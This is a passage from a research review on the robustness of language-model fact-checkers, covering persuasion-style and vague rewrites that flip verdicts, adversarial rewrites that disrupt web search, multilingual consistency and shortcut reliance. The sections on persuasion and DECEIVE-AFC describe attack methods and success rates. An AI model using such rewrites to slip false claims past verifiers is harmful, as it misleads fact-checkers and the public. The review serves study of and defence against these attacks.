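| Persuasion, worst technique for each claim | 16.4 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

RoBERTa lost 3 points to paraphrasing and 18 to a randomly chosen persuasion technique. The prompted Llama lost 12 points to persuasion and the fine-tuned one 14, so the weakness does not come mainly from training on FEVER. On FEVEROUS, persuasion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 89.4% to 72.6% and the prompted Llama's from 78.2% to 69.1%. Leite and colleagues repeated the FEVEROUS test on RoBERTa with rewrites by Llama and got 72.7%, so the effect does not depend on one generator. They did not test a prompted verifier larger than 8 billion parameters or a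 stronger generator.

Persuasive wording lowered accuracy far more on true claims than on false ones. Among the FEVER claims that RoBERTa had judged correctly, rewording with a randomly chosen persuasion technique changed 39.2% of the verdicts on true claims to false, but only 7.0% of those on false claims to true. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 44.9% and 3.9%.

Some of these errors are defensible. If someone adds to a true claim about a hit single that everyone is celebrating it, the evidence no longer supports the whole sentence. A verifier with a third label might answer Not Enough Information, but these verifiers could only choose between true and false. The prompted Llama was instructed to focus on the central fact, which should have made it disregard such additions, but it still lost 12 points.

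Evidence helps against persuasion. When RoBERTa saw only the claims, a randomly chosen persuasion technique made it accept 30.6% of the false FEVER claims it had previously rejected, compared with 7.0% when it also saw gold evidence.

### One random attempt or the best of fifteen

In the worst-case test, the attacker sees the verifier's probability for each of the 15 versions of a claim and submits the one that pushes the verifier furthest towards the wrong answer. RoBERTa then accepted 75.9% of the false FEVER claims it had previously judged correctly, more than ten times as many as when the technique was chosen at random.

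Much of that gap comes from having 15 attempts. Leite and colleagues report how often each technique made RoBERTa accept a false claim. If the techniques succeeded independently at those rates, at least one would work on about 74% of the false FEVER claims, which is close to the measured figure. On FEVEROUS, the same calculation gives 57%, but the measured rate was 43.4%, so the techniques tended to work on the same claims. The worst-case accuracy would probably be higher with five attempts and lower with fifty, so it should not be compared with results that allow a different number of attempts.

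A real attacker would usually see the verifier's verdict but not its probability, and a platform can limit how many versions one person submits. But someone without any access to the verifier can still post all 15 versions. At a success rate of 7.0%, about one of them would get past the verifier on average.

Errors in the rewrites affect worst-case accuracy more than accuracy on a random rewrite. In the human check, about 10% of the rewrites no longer had their original label. If these errors were independent, about 79% of claims would have at least one among their 15 rewrites. The attacker looks for the rewrite most likely to change the verdict, and one whose meaning has changed is a likely choice. The verifier therefore made fewer real mistakes than its 16.4% accuracy suggests.

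### Vague wording

Vague wording was the most damaging technique, and it affected both search and verdicts. The table shows results for five techniques. The first two columns give the share of false claims that each technique made RoBERTa accept even with gold evidence. The others give the drop, in percentage points, in the share of relevant Wikipedia pages that appeared in the top five search results on FEVER, first with a search that matches words and then with one that compares meaning.

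| Technique | False claims accepted, FEVER | False claims accepted, FEVEROUS | Pages lost, word search | Pages lost, meaning search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 38% | 15% | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| Appeal to popularity | 5% | 6% | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| Unrelated topic | 1% | 1% | 14.2 | 2.7 |

Vague wording removes the names, dates and other specific terms that a search depends on. These terms also allow a verifier to detect contradictions. If the evidence gives 30 days and the claim gives 50, the conflict is obvious, but it is less obvious when the claim gives a rough period in months. Repetition keeps the specific terms, so it hardly affects search, but it can draw attention away from the false part of the claim.

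Leite and colleagues suggest that vague wording worked less well on FEVEROUS than on FEVER because FEVEROUS has richer evidence. Its claims are also about three times as long, so a rewrite that makes one detail vague leaves more of the others intact.

### Do vague claims keep their label?

To check the labels, a trained annotator read 690 rewrites, 30 per technique, next to the gold evidence but without the original claim. Among the 15 techniques in the main tests, 90.2% of the rewrites kept their label, 8.2% could no longer be verified, and 1.6% had the opposite label. For vague wording, 28 of 30 kept their label, but with such a small sample, the true share could be from about 78% to 99%.

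The gold evidence may also have made vague claims seem clearer than they are. One original claim was that the eggs of the Malaysian plover, a shorebird, take 50 days to hatch. The rewrite referred only to "the species" and gave the period as about a month and a half. An annotator with a passage about the plover can tell which species the claim means and that the period is too long, but a person or search engine given only the rewrite cannot. The claim keeps its label when the right evidence is supplied, but Not Enough Information would be a reasonable verdict for a fact-checker who has to search for evidence. Leite and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which vague claims caused substantial disagreement among human fact-checkers.

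People also disagree about whether a rewrite keeps a claim's meaning. When Wu and colleagues asked four researchers to judge this for rewritten scientific claims, agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second measure, which accounts for most answers being yes, gave 0.71. The researchers agreed that rewrites rarely changed the meaning but often disagreed about which ones did.

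Mistakes in the original dataset are another problem. Leite and colleagues give an example of a successful attack on the claim that *Honeymoon* is the singer Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. FEVER labels the claim false, although the gold evidence describes it as her fourth studio album and third major-label record. The claim is true, so the attack corrected RoBERTa's verdict.

### Rewrites that disrupt a web search

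Leite and colleagues tested search and verdicts separately, on Wikipedia. *DECEIVE-AFC*, by Ou, Chen and colleagues, tested three complete fact-checking systems that search the web (HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME) on 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true. GPT-4o rewrote the claims to make them harder to search for or harder to reason about, or to turn a single fact into a multi-hop claim. GPT-4o developed the rewrites against a stand-in fact-checker, so the results show how well the attacks transfer to the three systems. The table compares these results, in percent, with those for four kinds of spelling noise from FactEval.

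| System | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, spelling noise | Accuracy, rewrites | Success rate, spelling noise | Success rate, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 69.1 to 73.4 | 61.9 | 4.3 to 8.5 | 19.5 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 55.2 to 59.7 | 51.1 | 6.7 to 12.1 | 18.8 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 70.6 to 73.1 | 53.7 | 5.8 to 8.9 | 31.4 |

The row for HiSS leaves out the noise that replaces letters with digits, because HiSS declined to judge many of those claims.

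The two sets of success rates may not use the same formula. For spelling noise, the success rate is close to the fall in accuracy in percentage points, but for the rewrites it is about a quarter larger than that fall. The accuracy figures avoid this problem and support the same conclusion, since DEFAME's accuracy fell by 25 points on the rewrites and by at most 8 on spelling noise. Its accuracy on the rewritten set was only slightly above the 50.2% it would have scored by calling every claim false.

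Some of the loss may come from how these systems search for evidence. The stand-in fact-checker judged 90.5% of the original claims correctly, and Ou and colleagues explain that its search often found published fact-checks containing the claim and the verdict. If the other systems found such articles too, a rewrite could succeed because the search no longer led to them. That would be a serious weakness in practice, but it would not show that the rewrites made the systems worse at weighing evidence.

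### How strict was the validity check?

Ou and colleagues used two standards to decide whether a rewrite had kept its meaning. While GPT-4o was rewriting a claim, the new version's similarity to the original had to be at least 0.85, where 1 is identical, and a separate model had to judge that each version followed from the other. For the final results, a similarity of 0.7 was enough and the rewrite only had to avoid an explicit contradiction. They argue that misleading a fact-checker often requires subtle shifts in meaning, which can lower these scores even when the core fact is intact.

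The looser standard could allow a rewrite to turn a false claim into a true one. Removing the wrong date from a claim may make it correct, and the new claim would not contradict the original. Measuring similarity would not reliably catch this, as Cen and colleagues found with rewrites that left out details. People checked the rewrites that met only the looser standard, but Ou and colleagues do not report how many of these rewrites there were or how often the checkers agreed.

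In a further test on the stand-in fact-checker, the check on meaning had little effect on how many verdicts changed, but it made more of those changes valid. With the check in place during rewriting, 42.1% of the claims received a changed verdict and 36.6% counted as valid successes. Without it, the figures were 43.3% and 23.1%. About 13% of the changed verdicts were therefore invalid with the check and 47% without it, even by the looser standard.

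Few defences have been tested. Liu and colleagues found defences against 10 of the 38 attacks on claims in their survey, and most of those attacks predate current language models. Ou and colleagues suggest training verifiers on pairs of original and rewritten claims, and checking a system's search queries before it relies on the results, but they tested neither. Aarnes and Setty's work on altered numbers suggests that training can greatly improve results on the kinds of edit a verifier has seen but may not help with others.

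## Does robustness carry over to other languages?

A faithful translation changes almost every word of a claim but should not change its verdict. Verifiers often have to check translated claims because false claims spread between languages. Research cited in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) found that about 33% of recurring misinformation claims appear in more than one language.

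### Four settings

The examples below all use the false claim that Italy won the 1994 World Cup final.

| Setting | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence in the same language | "A Itália venceu a final da Copa de 1994", checked against a Portuguese match report | The model may understand Portuguese less well than English |
| Claim and evidence in different languages | The Portuguese claim, checked against an Italian match report | The search may miss the Italian page, or the model may fail to match terms across languages |
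| Claim translated into English first | Software turns the claim into English and checks it against English evidence | The translation may lose a "not" or change a name or number |
| Mixed or romanised text | "Italy ne 1994 ka World Cup final jeeta tha", which is Hindi in Latin letters with English words | Spelling varies, and the model may have seen little text of this kind |

Most available tests cover the first and third settings. Several supply no evidence, so they measure a model's knowledge and its grasp of the language together.

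### Damaged evidence in four languages

Shah's study of deleted and altered evidence also covers German, Greek and Romanian. It uses EuroVerdict, a set of claims and fact-checking articles in eight European languages, with 190 claims for each language tested. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checker's article, after GPT-4o-mini removed any sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict. GPT-4o-mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English for a separate test. The table shows percentage accuracy with the articles otherwise intact.

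| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | 58.4 |
| German | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| Greek | 24.7 | 46.8 |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Romanian | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5 | 42.6 |

The claims differ between languages, so some of the gap between English and Romanian may come from how hard the claims are. The translated rows avoid this problem because they use the same claims. Llama judged 75 more of the 190 Greek claims correctly when they were translated into English, and 62 more of the Romanian ones. Qwen gained only 8 and 16. Translation adds no facts, so much of Llama's trouble must come from how it handles Greek and Romanian. However, the translator was a stronger model than Llama and had already done part of the work of interpreting the claims.

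Shah attributes the remaining gap to context lost in translation, but the comparison can't show this because the English row contains different claims. Shah describes translating only the claims. If the articles stayed in Greek, Llama did fairly well at checking English claims against Greek evidence.

The scoring is unclear too. Shah writes that only claims labelled Refuted counted. But every published percentage matches a whole number of claims out of 190, and Llama's German score works out to 134 correct verdicts, although only 109 German claims are labelled Refuted. The scores may therefore include other claims, perhaps with Refuted treated as the right answer for every claim. In any case, they mostly reflect how often a model answered Refuted. A model that tended to accept statements in Romanian would score badly even if it could still tell true ones from false ones.

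Shah damaged the evidence in four ways, each at two levels (40% and 70% of the affected sentences). Altering the sentences most similar to the claim did the most harm, usually followed, in order, by deleting those sentences, deleting random ones and replacing some with unrelated text. On German claims at the milder level, Llama's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.8% with unrelated text, 49.5% with random deletions and 30.5% with alterations. At the harsher level, its accuracy with alterations was 24.2% on German claims and 16.8% on English ones.

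Shah concludes that the accuracy gap between high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text and datasets, and low-resource ones widens as evidence gets worse. Llama's results with altered evidence contradict this for English and Romanian. The gap was 62 points with intact articles, but it could be at most 22.1 points after the alterations, because Llama's English accuracy was then no higher than 22.1%. Llama also did better on German than on English with altered evidence.

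Two other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, rated the explanations out of 25. With intact evidence, the average ratings were 19.0 for English, 17.6 for German, 15.4 for Greek and 13.5 for Romanian. After the heaviest alterations, DeepSeek's rating of Llama's English explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5, while accuracy fell sharply. Shah takes this as a sign that the ratings understate the damage. But the raters judged only how well each explanation used the evidence it was given, so an explanation that faithfully follows a falsified article deserves a fairly good rating.

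### The same statement in eight languages

A test needs the same claims in every language to separate the effect of language from the difficulty of the claims. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 such claims, half of them true, and gave the models no evidence. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows six of the eight models.

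| Model | English | German | Polish | Chinese | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.772 | 0.669 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.585 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.762 | 0.820 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.855 | 0.820 | 0.642 |
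| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.879 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.861 | 0.851 |

Larger models mostly closed the gap, but not always, as DeepSeek's Arabic score shows. Across all eight models, 15.7% of the claims that a model judged correctly in English received the wrong verdict in another language. Ahmad and colleagues describe the claims as a mixture of news and encyclopedic facts, but took them from BMLAMA-53, which builds on earlier tests of factual knowledge. The results may therefore apply less to the claims fact-checkers usually handle.

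If a model leans towards "true" equally on every claim in a language, its verdicts change but its AUROC does not. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, measured accuracy on true and false statements separately. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, made four false versions of each by swapping one of the names or other entries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write every version as a sentence in eight languages. The table gives the percentage of true statements each model accepted, then the percentage of false ones it rejected, averaged over the four kinds of false version.

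| Model | English | Spanish | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 / 72 | 79 / 68 | 85 / 53 | 88 / 26 | 88 / 27 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79 / 75 | 70 / 78 | 74 / 73 | 74 / 56 | 76 / 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61 / 84 | 52 / 87 | 50 / 87 | 42 / 86 | 40 / 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 / 84 | 71 / 84 | 72 / 84 | 70 / 81 | 67 / 84 |

On true statements alone, Llama did better in Korean than in English, but it also accepted nearly three quarters of the false Korean statements. Qwen3 failed to accept most of the true Korean statements, although some of its errors were "unsure" answers, which Park and colleagues counted as wrong. The same change of language can therefore make one model more likely to accept statements and another less likely to. A lean towards acceptance might also explain why the same Llama model scored very low on Shah's Greek and Romanian claims, where nearly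 every correct answer was Refuted, but no one has checked whether it has that lean in those two languages.

Newer and larger models are much more consistent across languages. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) asked three models whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question was correct, using the same questions in English and 22 other languages. This task resembles claim verification without evidence. One of the models, Jev, is cheaper and outputs the probability of each verdict and no text. GPT-6.1 gave the same judgment as in English 97.8% of the time, Jev 93.4% and Qwen3.8-27B 85.7%.

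Jev's losses were concentrated in the low-resource languages. Its judgments agreed with its English ones 77.5% of the time in Yoruba but 96.8% in Albanian, so the category predicts performance only roughly. On average across the low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's judgments went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev had rejected in English and now accepted. These made up 8.25% of its judgments in low-resource languages and 1.88% in high-resource ones. GPT-6.1's rate in low-resource languages was 1.03%. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers.

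*M4FC* (2025), a dataset of claims with images, shows a similar pattern. Commercial models did about as well in other languages as in English, while openly available models varied much more.

### Mixed languages and Latin letters

There is little evidence on how prompted verifiers handle text that mixes languages. *HiFACTMix* (Thakur, Sharma and Chopra, 2025) collected 1,500 political claims in Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English, from the chief ministers of 28 Indian states. About 55% of the words are English. Its system reached 84.3% accuracy and the best alternative 75.2%, but none of the alternatives was a prompted general model. The paper is also inconsistent about its fourth label, which is Unverified in the data and Partially False in the classifier's output. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests models on romanised instructions that mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, but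 none of its seven tasks is claim verification. The closest is deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Results from related tasks conflict. In *Script Gap* (2025), models sorting medical messages by urgency did 8.6% worse on average when people wrote Indian languages in Latin letters. The models identified the symptoms correctly in their written reasoning, but their final decisions were less reliable. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), Qwen3 30B made more reasoning errors on questions that mixed languages than on the English originals, but far fewer of those errors when the mixed text was transliterated. Tests of a verifier for Hinglish posts should probably include both scripts.

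### Weaker understanding or weaker evidence?

Four explanations for the gap recur in this research: poorer understanding of the language, less evidence on the web, translation errors, and differences in how fact-checkers label claims.

The results so far favour poorer understanding as the explanation, at least for small models. Ahmad and colleagues examined this more closely with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. The probe scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 on average in the other languages, while the models' own answers scored 0.870 and 0.823. By this accounting, a little over half of the gap in the models' answers between English and the other languages comes from weaker information inside the model, and the rest from failing to turn that information into the right answer.

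They then adjusted the model's internal activity on non-English claims with a rotation and a shift, calculated from 750 claims in both languages. This needed no retraining and closed 75% of the gap on average. Llama 3B's score on Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. When they paired the claims with the wrong translations, the adjustment made results much worse, so the gain did not come from an arbitrary change to the model's activity.

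Weaker search in some languages cannot explain these results, because the models received either no evidence or, in Shah's tests, the relevant article. It can still add errors in a system that searches. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) notes that common methods for finding earlier fact-checks often do worse in low-resource languages. But search remains useful. In *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025), which uses the same claims in both languages, verifiers with search scored highest in each. Testing one verifier with gold evidence and then with retrieved evidence in every language would show how much of the gap comes from search.

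### Errors introduced by translation

Translation mistakes can change a verdict. If the software drops the "not" from "Italy did not win the final", a true claim becomes false. German writers write 1,500 as "1.500", which an English reader would take for one and a half. Translation software might also correct a false claim while translating it. SUCEA's rewriting model did this by design, to improve its search.

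*XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) can isolate such mistakes. This version of FEVER in six languages has both professional and machine translations of the test claims and evidence, so a drop in accuracy from the professional to the machine translations would measure the effect of machine translation. It does not separate errors in negations, names and numbers, which would have to be counted by type. For numbers, one result is encouraging. Training on altered English claims raised the accuracy of Aarnes and Setty's model on Spanish ones from 96.4% to 97.5%.

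Garbled sentences probably do not explain Llama's results in Korean, since Gemini rejected as many false statements in Korean as in English. However, Gemini wrote the sentences, which may have made them easier for it to process than for other models.

Despite the risk of translating first, models were often more accurate when they checked claims in English translation than in the original language, according to *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of the field. The language of the instructions seems to matter less. When Liu, Fan and Fu gave Jev instructions in the language of the question, its accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 89.4% with English instructions.

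### Different fact-checkers, different labels

Gupta and Srikumar (2021) built *X-FACT*, the first large multilingual benchmark of claims that professional fact-checkers had judged. It has 31,189 claims in 25 languages and seven labels, including "partly true/misleading" and "complicated/hard to categorize". Their best model had an F1 score of about 40%.

The dataset's test sets help to separate the effect of language from that of labelling. One holds claims in languages the model saw in training but from fact-checking sites it did not, while another, as *SEEK* (2026) explains, holds claims from new sites in new languages. The 2021 model scored 41.9% on familiar sites and languages, 16.2% on new sites in familiar languages and 16.7% when both were new. The score therefore fell when the site changed, and a new language did not lower it further. Sites differ in their topics as well as their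 labelling standards, so labelling may be only part of the cause.

Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *When Scale Meets Diversity*, repeated the test with newer models. XLM-R, a small model fine-tuned on X-FACT, scored 57.7%, 47.6% and 43.2%, so the change of site again lowered its score more than the change of language. Three general models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored at most 14.8% on familiar sites when prompted with one example per label, and fine-tuning raised the best score only to 16.9%. These general models are small and dated, and few current systems have to choose between seven labels.

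Studies that use different claims for each language cannot separate these causes. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and four other models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, without giving them evidence. GPT-3.5's error rate was 49.9% in Serbian, 46.0% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German. The study merged the fact-checkers' labels into true and false, counting "partly false" as false, and GPT-3.5 made more errors on partly false claims. It would therefore appear to do worse in countries whose fact-checkers often use that label.

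Their statistical analysis controlled for the label, the type of claim, its age and other factors. The odds of an error were still about 2.3 times as high for Arabic as for English, 2.0 times for Italian and 1.7 times for Polish, so labels explain only part of the gap. The amount of digital text in a language isn't a full explanation either, since Italian and Arabic both have plenty. ChatGPT 3.5's results in *Poly-FEVER* (2025) suggest the same. Its accuracy on FEVER claims and their translations was 65.9% in English, 57.4% in Georgian and 45.5% in Arabic.

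### Is translation just another paraphrase?

Translating a claim into another language is similar in form to the rewordings of English claims by Thorne and Vlachos. Researchers also translate English sentences into another language and back to produce paraphrases.

The failures look different, though. English paraphrases lowered the FEVER score of the prompted Llama 3 8B that Leite and colleagues tested by 3 to 8 points. Llama 3.1 8B did about 39 points worse on Greek claims than on their English translations. In at least two of its weaker languages, Korean and Japanese, its errors also leaned toward accepting claims, including most of the false ones. The verifiers that failed on rewordings had relied too much on particular English words and phrases, whereas a verifier that fails on a translated claim may never have learned to judge claims well in that language.

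The distinction may be disappearing for the strongest models. GPT-6.1 changed only 2.2% of its judgments between English and another language. It might change at least as many between two English wordings, but Liu, Fan and Fu did not test this. Randomness could also account for some changes, and *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds that repeated runs vary more in lower-resource languages. A fair test of consistency would therefore ask each question several times in every language and include a second English wording.

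## Did larger models stop relying on shortcuts?

Larger models usually did better than smaller ones at judging claims in languages other than English, as well as on many of the English tests. But a higher score does not show how a model reaches its verdicts. Cues such as "did not" may matter less because larger models compare the claim with the evidence, or because they now respond to some other irrelevant feature that the older tests kept constant.

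### Removal and displacement

These explanations can be called removal and displacement. Both concern features that have no bearing on the correct verdict, such as the order of the passages in the prompt. For a feature *f* and a model of size *s*, the influence of the feature is:

I(*f*, *s*) = (share of verdicts that change when only *f* changes) − (share that change when nothing changes)

The second term is the noise from running the same model twice. As models grow, the influence of every irrelevant feature shrinks towards zero under removal. Under displacement, the influence of the word cues that misled BERT also shrinks, but the influence of at least one other feature stays clearly above zero.

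| Change, with everything else fixed | Removal predicts | Displacement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Add "not" to the claim | Larger models make fewer errors | Larger models make fewer errors |
| Put the passages in another order | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change |
| Replace the passage with one that says the opposite | The verdict reverses | The verdict may stay the same |
| Remove the passage that settles the claim | The verdict becomes Not Enough Information | The verdict may stay the same |

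The old attacks alone therefore cannot show which of the two explanations is right. Displacement is also easy to confirm by accident, because a researcher who tries enough features will probably find one that still changes some verdicts. In a fair test, the researcher names the feature beforehand and checks that it is irrelevant. A publisher's name, for example, is often relevant. Some errors fit neither explanation, such as when a model adds up figures wrongly or requires more evidence than the annotators did.

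### What a claim-only score means now

BERT's claim-only score on FEVER came mostly from the wording of the claims, but a large language model could get the same score from wording or from knowing the facts.

In 2023, Guan and colleagues tested both kinds of model without evidence on FEVER claims labelled only true or false. A 780-million-parameter model fine-tuned on FEVER judged 77.3% of the claims correctly, and ChatGPT, which received only a prompt, judged 82.0% correctly. Always answering "true" would have scored 51.7%. The similar scores may have different causes, because the fine-tuned model had seen thousands of examples of how FEVER's annotators worded false claims, while ChatGPT had probably learned more of Wikipedia's content. On FoolMeTwice, whose claims players wrote to fool each other, the scores were 59.4% and 66.7%. These drops don't distinguish between the causes, because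 the players' claims may contain fewer wording cues and also concern less familiar facts.

A few further tests can separate them. The table shows what to expect from a verifier that relies entirely on one source of information.

| Test | Relies on the evidence | Relies on wording | Relies on stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real claims, no evidence | Near guessing | Above guessing | Above guessing |
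| Claims about invented people, no evidence | Near guessing | Above guessing | Near guessing |
| Claims about events after the training data, no evidence | Near guessing | Above guessing | Usually near guessing |
| Real claims, with a passage that contradicts the truth | Follows the passage | Ignores the passage | Ignores the passage |

Testing a model on claims about invented people or recent events separates its reliance on wording from its reliance on prior knowledge. Giving it a passage that contradicts the claim tests whether it uses the evidence instead of either. Recent events are a weaker control than invented people because a model can still judge some new claims implausible from general knowledge, such as a claim that a country abolished its army overnight.

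Another control is a classifier too simple to know much about the world. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, one such classifier looked only at which words a claim contained. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two Llama 3.1 models, first without evidence and then with passages from a word-matching search.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Word classifier, claims only | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
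|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 27.9 | 55.2 | 31.0 → 52.6 | 64.0 → 70.8 |
| SciFact | 33.4 | 42.7 | 46.0 → 46.3 | 47.0 → 47.3 |
| ClimateCheck | 34.9 | 60.2 | 52.6 → 28.2 | 53.9 → 34.5 |
| Climate-FEVER | 24.2 | 39.6 | 39.0 → 42.9 | 24.0 → 44.2 |

On ClimateCheck, a set of social media posts about the climate, the word classifier beat both Llama models even when the models had evidence. The dataset evidently contains strong cues, at least for a classifier trained on its labels. The Llama models had no such training, so the result does not show that they used the cues. The labels are also uncertain. Two annotators who relabelled a sample of the errors reached an agreement of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the paper treats differences below about five points as noise.

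A claim-only score also depends on how willing the model is to answer. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims directly. It labelled nearly half of them Not Enough Evidence and decided the rest from stored knowledge. They then had the model write supporting, refuting or neutral texts to guide the search for evidence. About half of the evidence found was unique to each version, but the final verdicts were stable. Any of the three sets of evidence may have been good enough, or the evidence may have had little influence on the verdicts.

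### Evidence that contradicts the facts

Guan and colleagues tested the influence of evidence more directly by giving the models false passages. ChatGPT wrote each passage, a single sentence that contradicted a true statement or restated a false one. The table shows the percentage of verdicts from FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters) and from ChatGPT that were correct in the real world.

| Evidence in the prompt | FEVER, FLAN-T5 | FEVER, ChatGPT | FoolMeTwice, FLAN-T5 | FoolMeTwice, ChatGPT |
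|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 82.0 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| Annotated evidence | 93.3 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| Ten random passages | 64.8 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| False passage | 9.4 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| False passage and annotated evidence | 48.1 | 58.9 | 29.9 | 43.7 |

Guan and colleagues treat the low scores in the last two rows as a weakness, which is right if a verifier should find the truth. If it should report what the evidence supports, a low score is correct when it sees only the false passage. By that second standard, FLAN-T5 followed the passage on about 91% of FEVER claims and ChatGPT on 76%. ChatGPT, which has more stored knowledge, was therefore less faithful to the evidence, as expected from displacement. But the prompt asked whether the statement was factual, so drawing on memory did not violate the instructions. The models also differ in design and training, not only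 in size.

Giving ChatGPT random passages instead of no evidence lowered its accuracy on FEVER by about 20 points. The model had no way to abstain, and it may have answered "false" whenever the passages failed to support the claim.

The symmetric FEVER set would be the natural test for newer models because its claims alone give no clue to the verdict, but there seem to be no published results for prompted language models on it. The nearest substitute is the VitaminC test by Aarnes and Setty, in which a Qwen3 8B model without fine-tuning got 84.3% of the pairs right. A verifier that ignored the evidence would have scored zero, so even a fairly small prompted model no longer fails the way BERT did on the symmetric set. However, the VitaminC pairs cover only numerical claims, and because they come from real Wikipedia revisions, they don't test whether a model follows a passage that contradicts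 its memory, as the symmetric set's invented facts do.

### Comparing sizes within a family

Models from the same developer allow a better test of size because they share much of their design and training. Guan and colleagues gave FLAN-T5 retrieved evidence and measured the correlation between its scores and human judgments. As the model grew from 780 million to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.858 to 0.886 and 0.902 on FEVER, and from 0.616 to 0.666 and 0.688 on FoolMeTwice. The second increase in size produced smaller gains than the first, and the correlation on FoolMeTwice remained far from perfect.

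In the comparison of Llama models, the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one with retrieved evidence on all four datasets, but its lead was large only on AVeriTeC, at 18 points. AVeriTeC was also the only dataset where it was far ahead without evidence, by 33 points. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, so the larger model may remember more of them. Replacing the retrieved passages with annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points for the smaller model and by 14 to 22 for the larger one, so both clearly used the evidence and depended on its quality to a similar degree.

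Tests with negated questions give clearer but partial evidence that larger models stopped relying on shortcuts. When a question was negated, the larger Gemma models that Yoon and colleagues tested repeated their original answers less often than the smaller ones did.

### A larger judge that decides less often

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of model sizes in fact-checking. They gave every model the same 300 AVeriTeC claims (105 Supported, 105 Refuted, 45 Not Enough Information and 45 Conflicting) and the same passages for each claim, usually eight. The passages combined the annotators' questions and answers about that claim with similar questions and answers written for other claims. The models could not search for more evidence.

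They also compared size with two other ways to use more computation. The first asks the same model five times, with the passages in different orders, and takes the majority verdict. The second, which they call a Tribunal, divides the task among several roles. An advocate and a challenger each quote passages for or against the claim, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without seeing which side its proposer put it on. Software derives the verdict from the quotations on which the auditor and proposer agree, and the Tribunal abstains if there are none.

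| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Supported, of 105 | Refuted, of 105 | Not Enough Information, of 45 | Conflicting, of 45 | Claims decided | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 79 | 72% |
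| Five votes, Qwen 9B | 196 | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 164 | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B | 156 | 50 | 71 | 35 | 0 | 153 | 79% |

Judging alone, the 27B model got 30 fewer claims right than the 9B model, and nearly all of the difference was on Supported claims. One claim named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the attack and the sentences but called the men only "the pair". The 9B model answered Supported, and the 27B model answered Not Enough Information because the names were missing. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger model followed that instruction more literally than the annotators had followed their own standard.

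This result fits neither hypothesis well. The 27B model relied on the evidence more strictly than the 9B model did. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the passages written for the claim, the 27B model still decided 21 of the 300 claims, compared with 43 for the 9B model. But it scored 10 points lower against the dataset's labels.

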